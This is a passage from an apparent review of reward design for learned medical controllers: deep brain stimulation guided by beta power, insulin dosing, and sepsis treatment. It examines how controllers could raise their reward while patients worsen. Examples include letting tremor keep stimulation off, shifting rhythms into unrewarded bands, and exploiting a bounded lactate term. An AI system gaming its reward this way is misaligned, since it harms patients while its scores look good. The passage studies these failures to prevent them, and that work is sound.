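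In the appendix, they also report a threshold reward, which applies a fixed penalty while low-beta power is above a limit and otherwise depends only on energy use. They reason that treatment works once power is below about half its diseased level, so complete suppression is unnecessary. With this reward, SAC and DDPG almost stopped stimulating in the basic level. Each used less than 0.2% of the energy of constant stimulation and left low-beta power at around 86%.

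A fixed penalty for exceeding the limit makes that outcome easy to reach. Suppose the reward subtracts 10 whenever the marker is above the limit and 1 for each unit of stimulation, and five units are needed to bring the marker below the limit. As the agent increases stimulation from zero to four units, the total penalty rises from 10 to 14. It drops to 5 only at the fifth unit. An agent that explores in small steps learns that stimulation lowers its reward. Nguyen and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because its penalty shrinks as the marker approaches the limit.

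The shape of the reward may not be the only cause, since Kuzmina and colleagues also gave energy ten times as much weight in the threshold reward as in the main one. The threshold also did not always do harm. In the drift level, DDPG did much better with the threshold reward than with the main one, bringing low-beta power down to 61% with 42% of the energy.

Scar tissue creates a problem for any reward computed from the electrode's own recording. In a harder test, SAC and DDPG reduced their stimulation as the scar tissue built up, which Kuzmina and colleagues found counterintuitive. A likely explanation is that insulation weakens the recorded signal as well as the stimulation. If conductance simply scales the recording, a 25% loss lowers measured power by

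$$1-0.75^2\approx 44\%$$

with no change in the neurons. A loss of 29% would halve it, enough to satisfy a limit set at half the diseased level. The controller would then relax just as its pulses were reaching fewer cells.

The environment also contains oscillations at 4 to 12 Hz and 21 to 35 Hz, which are natural unrewarded markers. Kuzmina and colleagues explain that low and high beta are associated with different symptoms, and that slower theta oscillations also correlate with tremor and slowness. But the tables in the paper and its appendix give only low-beta power, so they do not show what happened to the other bands.

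There is reason to suspect that power moved into the unrewarded bands. In most of their experiments, Kuzmina and colleagues assumed that a pulse has the same effect at every point in a neuron's cycle. In their phase model, a pulse of amplitude $A$ then only changes the natural frequency of neuron $j$ from $\omega_j$ to $\omega_j+A\,g_j$ while it lasts, where $g_j$ is how strongly the pulse reaches that neuron. If it reaches all neurons equally, their relative timing stays the same, and the combined rhythm keeps its size but moves to a different frequency. A rhythm moved from 17 to 23 Hz would leave the rewarded band and appear at full strength in high beta. If the pulse reaches nearby neurons more strongly than distant ones, the neurons drift out of step, which weakens the combined rhythm as well as shifting it.

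SAC's pulses were consistently negative, around −4.7 volts. In this model, negative pulses slow the neurons, so any power they displaced would have moved towards the 4 to 12 Hz band. The appendix captions list "suppression or shift" of low-beta frequencies as the desired outcome, so a controller that only moved the rhythm to another frequency would still have scored well. Kuzmina and colleagues did not test charge-balanced pulses like those in Carter and colleagues' simulation, which would largely remove the slowing effect because their positive and negative halves would cancel.

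Checking for such a shift would not require new training. Rerunning the trained agents and computing power in all three bands would show whether the rhythm had weakened or moved to another frequency. If power at 4 to 12 Hz rose as low beta fell, that would be a clear case of a controller improving its target marker by making an unrewarded one worse.

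## Parkinson's patients: does lowering beta power also relieve tremor, slowness and speech problems?

Unlike simulated brains, patients have tremor, slowness and speech problems, so studies of patients can show whether these symptoms improve when beta power falls. Few of these studies used a controller that learns. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes most current systems as following one or two thresholds. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) still classes reinforcement learning for brain stimulation as largely preclinical or simulated, and warns against calling every closed-loop device AI.

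| Approach | What changes brain activity | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Neurofeedback | the patient's own effort | the patient |
| Threshold stimulation | current, set by a fixed rule | nothing, though clinicians adjust the thresholds |
| Stimulation guided by a personalised signal | current, set by a fixed rule | software that helps choose the signal beforehand |
| Offline reinforcement learning | current, set by a learned policy | the controller, between clinic visits |

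The threshold studies are still informative, because a given current has the same effect on symptoms whether a person or an algorithm wrote the rule that controls it. But a learned policy could use patterns of current that no clinician has tried, and these studies can't show how those patterns would affect symptoms.

### What a low beta reading can mean

Beta power tracks slowness best and rigidity somewhat less well. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, it explains about 17 to 20% of the variation in motor severity between patients (a correlation of 0.41 to 0.45). They caution that this figure does not measure how well beta power follows one patient's symptoms from moment to moment, which is what an adaptive stimulator needs.

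Beta power is a poor guide to tremor. Several groups have recorded lower beta activity during resting tremor, together with stronger activity at 3 to 7 Hz (the theta band), which includes the tremor frequency. Beta power also falls during voluntary movement. A low reading can therefore mean that treatment is working, that the patient is moving voluntarily, or that the patient has tremor.

### Patients who lowered their own beta power

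In *Subthalamic beta-targeted neurofeedback speeds up movement initiation but increases tremor*, He, Mostofi and colleagues trained twelve patients to suppress beta activity without stimulation. The patients had recently received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, and the wires were still accessible from outside the body. They had taken no Parkinson's medication overnight.

Each patient watched a basketball on a screen. Every 250 milliseconds a computer calculated beta power over the previous half second, and the ball dropped if the result exceeded a threshold. In the training condition, patients tried to keep the ball up for four to eight seconds. In the control condition, they only watched it. Two or three seconds later, they had to pinch finger and thumb together at a signal, as a test of reaction time.

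Training reduced the share of time with strong beta activity from 22.4% to 17.4% and shortened the average burst from 377 to 320 milliseconds. Patients also reacted faster, in 487 milliseconds instead of 511. But tremor often got worse. Five of the twelve patients had resting tremor during the experiment, which gave nine brain hemispheres to study, and tremor in the opposite hand worsened for seven of the nine. The score did not include tremor, because the ball's height depended only on beta power.

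He and colleagues randomised the order of the two conditions, so the instruction to keep the ball up probably caused both changes. It is less certain that it did so by lowering beta power. When they compared only trials with similar beta power, about three quarters of the total, they found no significant difference between the conditions in either reaction time or tremor. This suggests that both effects depended on beta power or something that changes with it. However, selecting trials this way may also select those in which the patient's mental effort failed. The training condition also still predicted more tremor in a statistical model that included beta and theta power.

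He and colleagues suggest that beta and theta rhythms in the subthalamic nucleus interact, so that suppressing one can strengthen the other. In their model, lower beta power and higher theta power each predicted more tremor. Mental effort could also explain the tremor, since the study had no sham condition in which patients tried just as hard to control a meaningless signal. He and colleagues argue against this explanation because two patients with tremor repeated the task the next day, and training increased their tremor more than it had on the first day, even though they controlled the ball better. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two patients, and better control could also reflect greater effort.

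### Stimulation that switches off when beta power is low

In most early trials of adaptive stimulation, the current came on when beta power was high and stopped when it was low. *Acute effects of adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Piña-Fuentes, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) tested this rule in 13 patients who needed a new battery, on average seven years after their first operation. Testing this late avoided the temporary symptom relief that inserting an electrode brings even without current. Each patient received adaptive, continuous and no stimulation in varying order, with two-minute breaks. Clinicians scored videos of the patients without knowing which condition each video showed.

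| Measure | No stimulation | Continuous | Beta-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness score (lower is better) | 12.90 | 11.87 | 11.09 |
| Time per step in a tapping test (ms) | 620 | 571 | 612 |
| Tremor score (lower is better) | 6.13 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Speech intelligibility in affected patients (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Time with current on | 0% | 100% | 49% |

The two tests of slowness gave different results. Compared with no stimulation, only beta-controlled stimulation significantly improved the clinical score, and only continuous stimulation significantly sped up tapping. Neither test showed a significant difference between the two kinds of stimulation, so the trial gives no good reason to prefer either for slowness.

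Both kinds of stimulation reduced tremor, but in two patients it came back when the adaptive stimulator switched off. Piña-Fuentes and colleagues concluded that patients with prominent tremor may need a modified adaptive strategy. They also suggested that tremor lowers beta power, which may keep the current off when the patient needs it.

Suppose the current turns on when beta power exceeds 10. Without current, a patient's beta power is 12 at rest but 8 during tremor. If tremor begins within seconds of the current stopping, before beta power has risen back to 10, beta power settles at 8 and the current stays off. Beta power, the target marker, then remains within its limit for as long as the tremor lasts.

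In *Beta-triggered adaptive deep brain stimulation during reaching movement in Parkinson's disease*, He, Baig and colleagues found a similar difference between symptoms. They analysed data from 12 patients who reached for targets on a screen and tapped their fingers. Beta-triggered stimulation improved these movements about as much as continuous stimulation, although it was on only 39% of the time. It also reduced resting tremor, but significantly less than continuous stimulation.

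The reaching study also addressed the concern that a beta-triggered device gives less current during movement. The chance that the stimulator was on dropped from about 40% before a reach to 33% in the first second of movement, but speed did not measurably fall. *Differential modulation of movement speed with state-dependent deep brain stimulation* (2025) describes the same problem and an alternative that raises the current whenever the patient moves.

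The same patients tried a faster version of the controller, which averaged beta power over 200 milliseconds instead of 400. It shortened the average beta burst, mostly by adding very short bursts. A reward for shorter bursts would therefore have increased, even though neither movement nor tremor improved.

### The same fall in beta power, opposite effects on tremor

Neurofeedback and stimulation both lowered beta power, but they had different effects on tremor and on gamma activity, the faster oscillations that strengthen during movement.

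| How beta power fell | Gamma activity | Movement | Resting tremor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurofeedback, compared with watching | rose | started sooner | increased |
| Beta-triggered stimulation, compared with none | fell a little | improved | decreased |
| Continuous stimulation, compared with none | fell more | improved about as much | decreased most |

The change in beta power alone therefore can't predict what happens to tremor, which also depends on how beta power is lowered. If lower beta power does promote tremor, stimulation must relieve tremor through some other, stronger effect. If lower beta power has no effect on tremor, something else about the neurofeedback task, such as effort, made tremor worse.

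Gamma activity may explain why continuous stimulation suppressed beta power more than triggered stimulation did without making patients move any faster. In the reaching study, lower beta power and higher gamma power each independently predicted faster movement. Continuous stimulation lowered both, so its effects on speed may have partly cancelled out. A reward based only on lowering beta power would not account for the drop in useful gamma activity.

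Speech depends more directly on the stimulation current. *Speech and Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease, Essential Tremor, and Dystonia* (2026), a review of many trials, reports that speech problems often appear at currents below those that best relieve movement symptoms. It cites two studies in which beta-controlled stimulation preserved intelligibility better than continuous stimulation. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease demonstrates reduced speech side effects* (Little, Tripoliti and colleagues, 2016) reported this advantage in a short-term test.

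The speech results in Piña-Fuentes and colleagues' trial agree, but the researchers counted patients as affected if their speech score fell under either kind of stimulation, so some decline in that group was certain. They also compared each kind with no stimulation but did not report a direct comparison between the two.

Beta-controlled stimulation may protect speech because it is off half the time and so delivers less current, not because it lowers beta power. If so, a controller that used more current to lower beta power further could make speech worse. A penalty on current, which designers usually add to save the battery, would then also partly protect speech.

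### Why a slower controller may spare tremor

The early trials suggest that patients with tremor would do worse on beta-guided stimulation. In a conference abstract, *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for tremor control in Parkinson’s disease*, Ramirez-Zamora, Herrington and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result. They reanalysed tremor scores from 60 participants in ADAPT-PD, the trial discussed in earlier sections.

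Tremor, scored from 0 to 40, was 0.9 points lower with two thresholds than with continuous stimulation, and 2.2 points lower in the 20 participants who rated their own tremor as at least mild. Tremor with a single threshold did not differ significantly from tremor with continuous stimulation in either group.

These findings are compatible with the early trials because ADAPT-PD kept the current above a minimum, while the early trials let it fall to zero. A minimum strong enough to prevent tremor would also prevent the loop in which tremor keeps the current off. This could explain why the single-threshold mode, which reacts within a fraction of a second, did no worse than continuous stimulation.

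The dual-threshold mode adjusts over minutes, so it mostly follows the slower rise and fall of medication and hardly responds to a few seconds of low beta power during tremor. It can also deliver more current than the patient had before. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues treated a separate group of patients with dual-threshold limits that averaged 1.71 and 2.28 milliamps, compared with a fixed 2.04 milliamps under continuous stimulation. If clinicians in ADAPT-PD chose limits similarly, their patients would have received extra current as medication wore off, which is often when tremor is worst.

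Busch and colleagues found that one patient's tremor returned whenever the current was at its lower limit, especially shortly before the next dose of medication. They raised that limit from 2.2 to 2.4 milliamps to improve control.

The tremor benefit in ADAPT-PD is far from secure. The analysis was post hoc, and participants knew when they had changed from continuous to adaptive stimulation. The two modes may not differ at all. Treating the 55 dual-threshold and 46 single-threshold participants as separate groups, the gap of 0.9 points between the modes is only about 1.5 standard errors:

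$$\frac{0.9-0.0}{\sqrt{2.83^2/55+3.18^2/46}}\approx 1.5$$

Many participants tried both modes, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but the abstract doesn't report one. People whose tremor returned during set-up may have left before the comparison.

Koeglsperger and colleagues accept that patients with tremor did not do worse in recent trials, and offer two possible explanations. Beta-guided control may work well in anyone with a strong beta signal, or success may depend less on the control rule than on something all the rules share. They advise clinicians to select patients by how stable their beta signal is, and not to exclude those whose main symptom is tremor. This advice is more permissive than that of Piña-Fuentes and colleagues, but it concerns slower devices that never switch off completely.

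### Results from patients at home

ADAPT-PD was an open-label trial. Participants knew when they were on continuous stimulation, but not which of the two adaptive modes they had during the 30-day comparison of those modes. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* reports that 40 participants completed the evaluation in the two-threshold mode and 35 in the one-threshold mode.

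The main outcome was the number of hours a day with symptoms under control and no troublesome involuntary movements. Under a limit the investigators added afterwards, participants met the goal if they lost less than two of these hours a day compared with continuous stimulation. With two thresholds, 91% of participants met the goal, and with one threshold, 79% did. This shows that most participants did not get much worse, but it does not show that they improved.

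Koeglsperger and colleagues report that good hours rose by about 1.4 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3 hours. The gain was clearer with two thresholds, where 22 people did better than on continuous stimulation and 13 did worse. With one threshold, 13 did better and 16 did worse. About 45% of participants preferred an adaptive mode that gave them fewer good hours. They may have valued something the diary did not record, such as steadier symptoms, or liked having the newer treatment.

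All but one of the side effects from stimulation resolved while clinicians set up and adjusted the device, and no serious device-related events occurred during the ten-month follow-up. Of the 45 people who entered follow-up, 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation. Among these long-term users, 63% reported better movement and 45% reported fewer side effects, but quality-of-life scores did not change.

Koeglsperger and colleagues criticise the trial for its unblinded comparison, its revised endpoint and its safety data, which have no comparison group on continuous stimulation over the same period. About a third of the 68 people enrolled were missing from the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their signal was too poor. The results therefore describe patients in whom the method had already worked reasonably well.

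The energy savings were also modest, at 11 to 15% depending on the mode and the report. Recording brain signals can increase a device's power demand by up to about 15%, so the battery may not last any longer. Reducing the current may still be worthwhile for speech.

Busch and colleagues followed eight patients on the commercial dual-threshold system, seven of whom completed the set-up. Patients answered questionnaires at home for about two weeks on each kind of stimulation, and knew which kind they were receiving. Average well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points. Ratings of general movement rose from 5.5 to 6.2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Scores for tremor (2.54 and 2.56) and involuntary movements (3.12 and 3.18) stayed almost the same.

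Part of the gain may come from the extra care these patients received, as they averaged nearly eight programming visits each. One patient's stimulation frequency was also raised from 85 to 125 Hz during the change, which improved tremor independently of adaptive control. Busch and colleagues did not measure speech systematically, although worse speech was one of the problems that led them to adjust the settings.

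Busch and colleagues also found that walking and involuntary movements created electrical artefacts that the stimulator registered as beta power, so it raised the current. Too much current can cause more involuntary movements, which then create more artefacts. This false rise in beta power leads to treatment that the patient doesn't need, unlike the tremor problem, in which the device withholds needed treatment because beta power has really fallen. The researchers responded by lowering the maximum current, recording from the less affected side of the brain and making the device wait longer before reacting.

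### Choosing the signal while the current is on

Most researchers chose beta power based on recordings made without stimulation, but an adaptive device has to read its signal while it stimulates. In *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2023) recorded from the subthalamic nucleus and the surface of the cortex in three patients during stimulation at several strengths. They used statistics and machine learning to search a wide range of frequencies for the best predictor of each patient's symptoms.

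Without stimulation or medication, four of the five hemispheres studied had a clear beta peak. With stimulation on, medication significantly changed beta power in only one patient, and at home beta power reliably followed symptoms in only one hemisphere. A narrow gamma rhythm followed symptoms much better. It occurs when medication is working and locks on to half the stimulation frequency, so pulses at 130 Hz produce a rhythm at 65 Hz. Predictions from gamma alone had an accuracy of 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and adding beta power raised this only to 0.76.

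Stimulation weakened the relationship between beta power and symptoms that had made beta power an appealing proxy. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law in patients. The treatment could still have been helping.

Oehrn and colleagues also guarded against improving one symptom at the expense of another. They tracked the symptom each patient said bothered them most, such as slowness, and the main symptom of the opposite state, such as involuntary movements. They compared gamma-guided with continuous stimulation for a month each, in randomised blocks of several days, without telling patients which was active.

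All three patients spent less time with their most bothersome symptom, and the opposite symptom stayed the same or improved. Wearable sensors also recorded smaller symptom swings in the two patients whose main symptoms affected their arms. Martinez-Nunez, Rozell and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, report that time with the most bothersome symptom fell by about half across these three patients and a fourth.

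The gamma-guided stimulators used about 15% more energy than continuous stimulation during waking hours, so part of the relief could come from the extra current. The opposite symptom did not worsen, which suggests the timing mattered too. The study had only four patients, but because it was blinded, it is stronger evidence of benefit than the larger open-label trial, at least for these patients.

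### A learned controller in four patients

*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested reinforcement learning in patients. The reward contained only one marker, plus a penalty for stimulation current, whereas the reward in the earlier simulation led by Gao set limits on two markers.

The controller observed the last ten readings of beta power from the subthalamic nucleus, which covered 20 seconds. Every two seconds it set the current to a fraction $a$ of the strength that clinicians had chosen for continuous stimulation. Its reward was

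$$r=\begin{cases}-0.3\,a & \text{if beta power was below the limit}\\ -1-0.3\,a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The controller trained *offline*, on stored recordings rather than while connected to the patient. The first recordings came from sessions with random currents above a safe minimum. Patients then visited the clinic about once a month and tried two to four policies in a day, with a session of continuous stimulation between them. Gao and colleagues added the new recordings to each patient's data and retrained the policies before the next visit. They also trained a much smaller neural network to imitate each policy, because an implant has little computing power.

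At the end of each session, which lasted 5 to 20 minutes, Gao and colleagues measured three things that the reward left out. A motion sensor measured how fast patients could open and close one hand, a smartwatch recorded how much of the session they had spent with at least mild tremor, and patients rated the treatment from 1 to 10. The researchers left these out of the reward because each session gave only one value of each for hundreds of decisions.

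The learned policies used 20 to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous stimulation, and the reduction was significant in all four patients. Beta power, hand speed, tremor and patient ratings did not differ significantly between the two in most comparisons. Most of these measures changed significantly when stimulation was off, so they could at least detect a complete loss of treatment.

Gao and colleagues interpret the lack of significant differences as equal effectiveness, but the data don't establish that. One patient spent only 80 minutes on the full-sized network, or between 4 and 16 sessions, and so few measurements could easily miss a moderate increase in tremor. An equivalence test would have required them to state in advance how much worsening was acceptable and then rule out anything larger.

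Hand speed was also a favourable outcome to choose, because in all four patients slowness in one hand correlated with beta power on the opposite side of the brain. Tremor was a harder test, particularly because in two patients it returned within seconds when the current was low. The reward does not penalise a controller for letting tremor return.

| Situation | Current $a$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
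| Beta power low, full current, no tremor | 1 | −0.30 |
| Beta power low, half current, no tremor | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Beta power high, no current | 0 | −1.00 |
| Beta power low because of tremor, no current | 0 | 0 |

If tremor alone brought beta power below the limit, the controller would earn the highest possible reward while the patient was untreated and shaking. This does not seem to have happened for long periods. Average beta power changed significantly in all four patients when stimulation was off, presumably by rising, so leaving it off would usually have earned a low reward. But the average could hide shorter periods when tremor lowered beta power, and a controller that acts every two seconds might exploit them.

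The three measures left out of the reward still influenced the controllers indirectly. Gao and colleagues added a learned policy's recordings to the training data only once these measures were clearly better than under random currents. They also built a model that predicts a policy's performance from past recordings, including hand speed, tremor and ratings, so that clinicians can choose which policies to test next. A policy that lowered beta power but left patients shaking would be less likely to be kept, even though tremor wasn't part of its reward. The good results may be partly due to this selection, so they don't show that the reward would be safe without it.

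Martinez-Nunez and colleagues describe a trial by the same group, which recruited six patients and placed electrodes in both the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus internus. A conventional controller, which adjusts the current in proportion to present and accumulated errors in beta power, gave these patients similar relief with less energy. Its effects on speech and gait had not yet been measured. The group's learned controllers can be trained on recordings made under this controller and under their own earlier versions.

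Tremor could be included in the reward. Gao and colleagues used a smartwatch that classified tremor once a minute, but they condensed its readings into a single figure per session. The minute-by-minute readings could have supplied a tremor score after every 30 decisions, often enough for a controller to learn that a low beta reading earns less reward when the patient's hand is shaking.

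## Learned controllers for blood sugar and sepsis

A brain stimulator acts mainly on one circuit, where several markers depend on the same few structures. Insulin and intensive care drugs act on the whole body, so a controller has more ways to improve one marker while worsening another. For insulin, researchers have trained controllers in a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they rely mostly on hospital records, which include whether the patient survived. The simulated brain could not provide that information.

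### Two insulin pumps with opposite rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained controllers on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the controller received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and set the next dose. The proxy reward was a low glycaemic risk, a measure of how likely the patient is to suffer an episode of dangerously low blood sugar. The true objective was a low cost of treatment, as a patient with little money might see it. With their prices, the cost is

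$$C=1350\,h+0.32\,u$$

dollars, where $h$ is the expected number of emergency visits and $u$ is the number of units of insulin. (A summary table in the paper gives the objective as minimising health risk, but the text and the calculation use cost.)

Larger neural networks reduced the risk further than smaller ones but gave more insulin, and the total cost rose. At these prices, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, a twelve-week supply for someone who uses 50 units a day. The larger networks must therefore have used more than 4,200 extra units for each additional visit they prevented. Insulin causes low blood sugar, so they presumably also timed their doses better.

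The true objective here is financial cost. A patient with free insulin would prefer the larger network, so the experiment shows a controller that fails to account for the cost of insulin. It gives no reason to think that lowering glycaemic risk damages health.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same type of simulator with the roles reversed. Their proxy prioritized a low insulin cost, and the true objective was a low score on a standard measure of health risk. The reference policy was a neural network that imitated a conventional feedback controller. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero mean less risk.

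| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Optimised for the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Best penalty on changes in the choice of dose | −73.4 |
| Best penalty on changes in how often each state and dose occur | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the health risk rose to about eight times that of the reference policy. The best penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Penalising only changes in the choice of dose did not improve on the reference policy, because small changes add up. If each dose left blood sugar 0.05 mmol/L higher than before, and the body corrected none of it, a day's 288 doses would add more than 14 mmol/L.

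The benefit depended heavily on the penalty's strength. For each strength Laidlaw and colleagues tried, the middle column below shows the correlation between proxy and true reward that would produce it in their formula.

| Penalty strength | Matching correlation | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.99995 | −164.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.9998 | −127.0 |
| 0.0025 | 0.999 | −93.3 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | −55.2 |
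| 0.01 | 0.98 | −47.5 |
| 0.025 | 0.87 | −50.9 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −113.3 |

Only three of the seven penalty strengths beat the reference policy. A correlation of 0.5 would call for a strength of 0.043, which lies between one that did well and one that did badly. The strongest penalty did worse, and its runs varied widely, even though it should have kept the controller close to the reference policy. Training may have become unreliable at that strength.

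In both experiments the controller has a single drug, and any increase in the dose raises the cost. A reward for low cost therefore discourages treatment. The simulator models only glucose control, so neither experiment tests whether a second disease marker, such as blood pressure, would improve along with blood sugar. In the ACCORD trial, intensive treatment lowered blood sugar but increased deaths, which is a reason not to assume that the rest of the disease would improve too.

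### Rewarding survival or rewarding organ scores

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. They track the illness partly by the SOFA score, which rates failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, and by blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen.

A designer can reward a controller for the patient's survival or for improvements in these markers. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, compare the two approaches. Komorowski and colleagues gave +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise. This reward is hard to misinterpret, but it gives one score for days of decisions. Raghu and colleagues added a reward at every step:

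$$r=C_0\,\mathbf 1[S'=S>0]+C_1\,(S'-S)+C_2\tanh(L'-L)$$

Here $S$ and $L$ are the SOFA score and lactate before the step, and $S'$ and $L'$ are their values after it. The first term applies when the SOFA score is above zero and does not change. The weights are negative, so a rise in either marker lowers the reward.

The hyperbolic tangent limits the effect of any single jump in lactate, but it also lets a controller gain reward without lowering lactate overall. Suppose lactate rises by 4 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next four. The rise lowers the reward by $|C_2|\tanh 4\approx1.00|C_2|$, and the four falls raise it by $4|C_2|\tanh 1\approx3.05|C_2|$. Lactate ends where it started, but the total reward has increased by about $2|C_2|$. Nothing suggests that a trained policy exploited this, but the reward would favour doing so.

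Riachi and colleagues describe a form of marker reward that closes such loopholes, which Ng and colleagues derived in 1999. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the patient's state, such as an estimate of the chance of survival, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ at each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a stay of $T$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

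If $\Phi$ is zero once the stay has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no treatment can change the state the patient arrived in. The best policy for survival therefore remains the best overall, and the markers only help the controller find it sooner. Neither Raghu and colleagues' reward nor a later one based on predicted mortality has this form.

Their policy also recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for the most severely ill patients. Raghu and colleagues blamed the small number of severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues, whose criticism Riachi and colleagues report, pointed to missing comparisons. Doctors treat severe sepsis aggressively, so the records pair high doses with high SOFA scores, which the reward penalises, and contain no untreated patients who did worse. For example, if every patient with a SOFA score of 15 received a high dose and earned −10, and every patient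 with a score of 5 received a low dose and earned −2, a network would have to extrapolate the value of a low dose at a score of 15. If it estimated −6, halfway between the two, it would rate the low dose above the high dose that these patients need.

### Markers to rule out treatments, survival to choose among them

Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, limit the influence of the markers by using them only to discard treatments. In the first stage, a network estimates a separate long-term value for each reward: survival, and the changes in SOFA and lactate over one and two time steps. These estimates form a vector $\mathbf Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and treatment $a$. The method then draws random weights $\mathbf w$ for the rewards and picks a treatment with probability

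$$\pi(a\mid s,\mathbf w)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta\,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf Q(s,b)}}$$

It makes at least three times as many draws as there are treatments and removes any treatment it never draws. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the draws on fewer treatments, so more are removed. With 25 treatments and 75 draws, a treatment with an average probability of 5% is kept 98% of the time, and one with 0.1% is kept only 7% of the time. In the second stage, a new controller learns to choose among the remaining treatments, with survival as its only reward.

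Shirali and colleagues first tested the method in a simulator with three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation) and four vital signs. Patients leave hospital when all their vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and die when three or more vital signs are abnormal. An ordinary controller that added the marker rewards to the survival reward did well when the markers had a weight of 0.1. When the weight was 1, its return fell from 2 to −8, below that of a controller rewarded for survival alone. This happened even though the vital signs determine survival in the simulator. It may be because discharge ends the marker rewards, so a controller can collect more reward by keeping a stable patient in treatment. The pruning method gave similar results across the weights they tried.

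They then applied it to 20,912 intensive care stays, where each treatment combined one of five levels of fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors. The strictest pruning left about four of the 25 treatments and gave the best estimated return, 66 with a standard error of 19, against 51.9 for the doctors. Since survival counts +100 and death −100, these returns correspond to survival rates of 83% and 76%. The difference is less than one standard error, so the data do not establish that the policy would save lives. In about half of the cases, this pruning also removed the treatment the doctor had chosen.

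Relying on markers can still do harm in the first stage, which could discard a treatment that improves survival but lowers SOFA and lactate only after the records end, 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. In the simulations, Shirali and colleagues used random weights that favoured each marker reward ten to one over survival. If they kept those settings for the hospital data, survival received on average only 1/41 of the total weight. Its influence would be larger than that fraction suggests, because survival is worth 100 points and a change in SOFA only a few.

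### When to start vasopressin

In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and sometimes add a second one, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to learn when to add vasopressin. Their reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

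| At the start of vasopressin | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who receive it | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since the onset of shock (median) | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (median, µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score (median) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (median, mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

For each hour, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared patients whose treatment agreed with the rule to those whose treatment did not, adjusting for recorded differences. Agreement was associated with 19% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). They also looked at two outcomes that were not separate terms in the reward. With agreement, the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were 53% lower, but the odds of needing mechanical ventilation were the same (odds ratio 1.00).

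This is the closest the sepsis studies come to testing joint improvement, and of the two outcomes, only the kidney one improved. If the rule had made patients less ill in general, ventilation should have become rarer too. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that vasopressin raises the filtration pressure in the kidneys, in which case the benefit would come from the drug's effect on the kidneys rather than from patients being less ill overall. However, neither outcome was fully outside the reward, because the SOFA score covers both the kidneys and the lungs.

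The reward also includes a term for lowering the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin partly substitutes for norepinephrine, so adding it lets doctors reduce that dose whether or not the patient is recovering. The circulation part of the SOFA score also depends on the norepinephrine dose, so the rule could earn reward twice for replacing one drug with the other. The association with mortality lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave all parts of the reward equal weight, and again when the rule made decisions every two hours instead of every hour.

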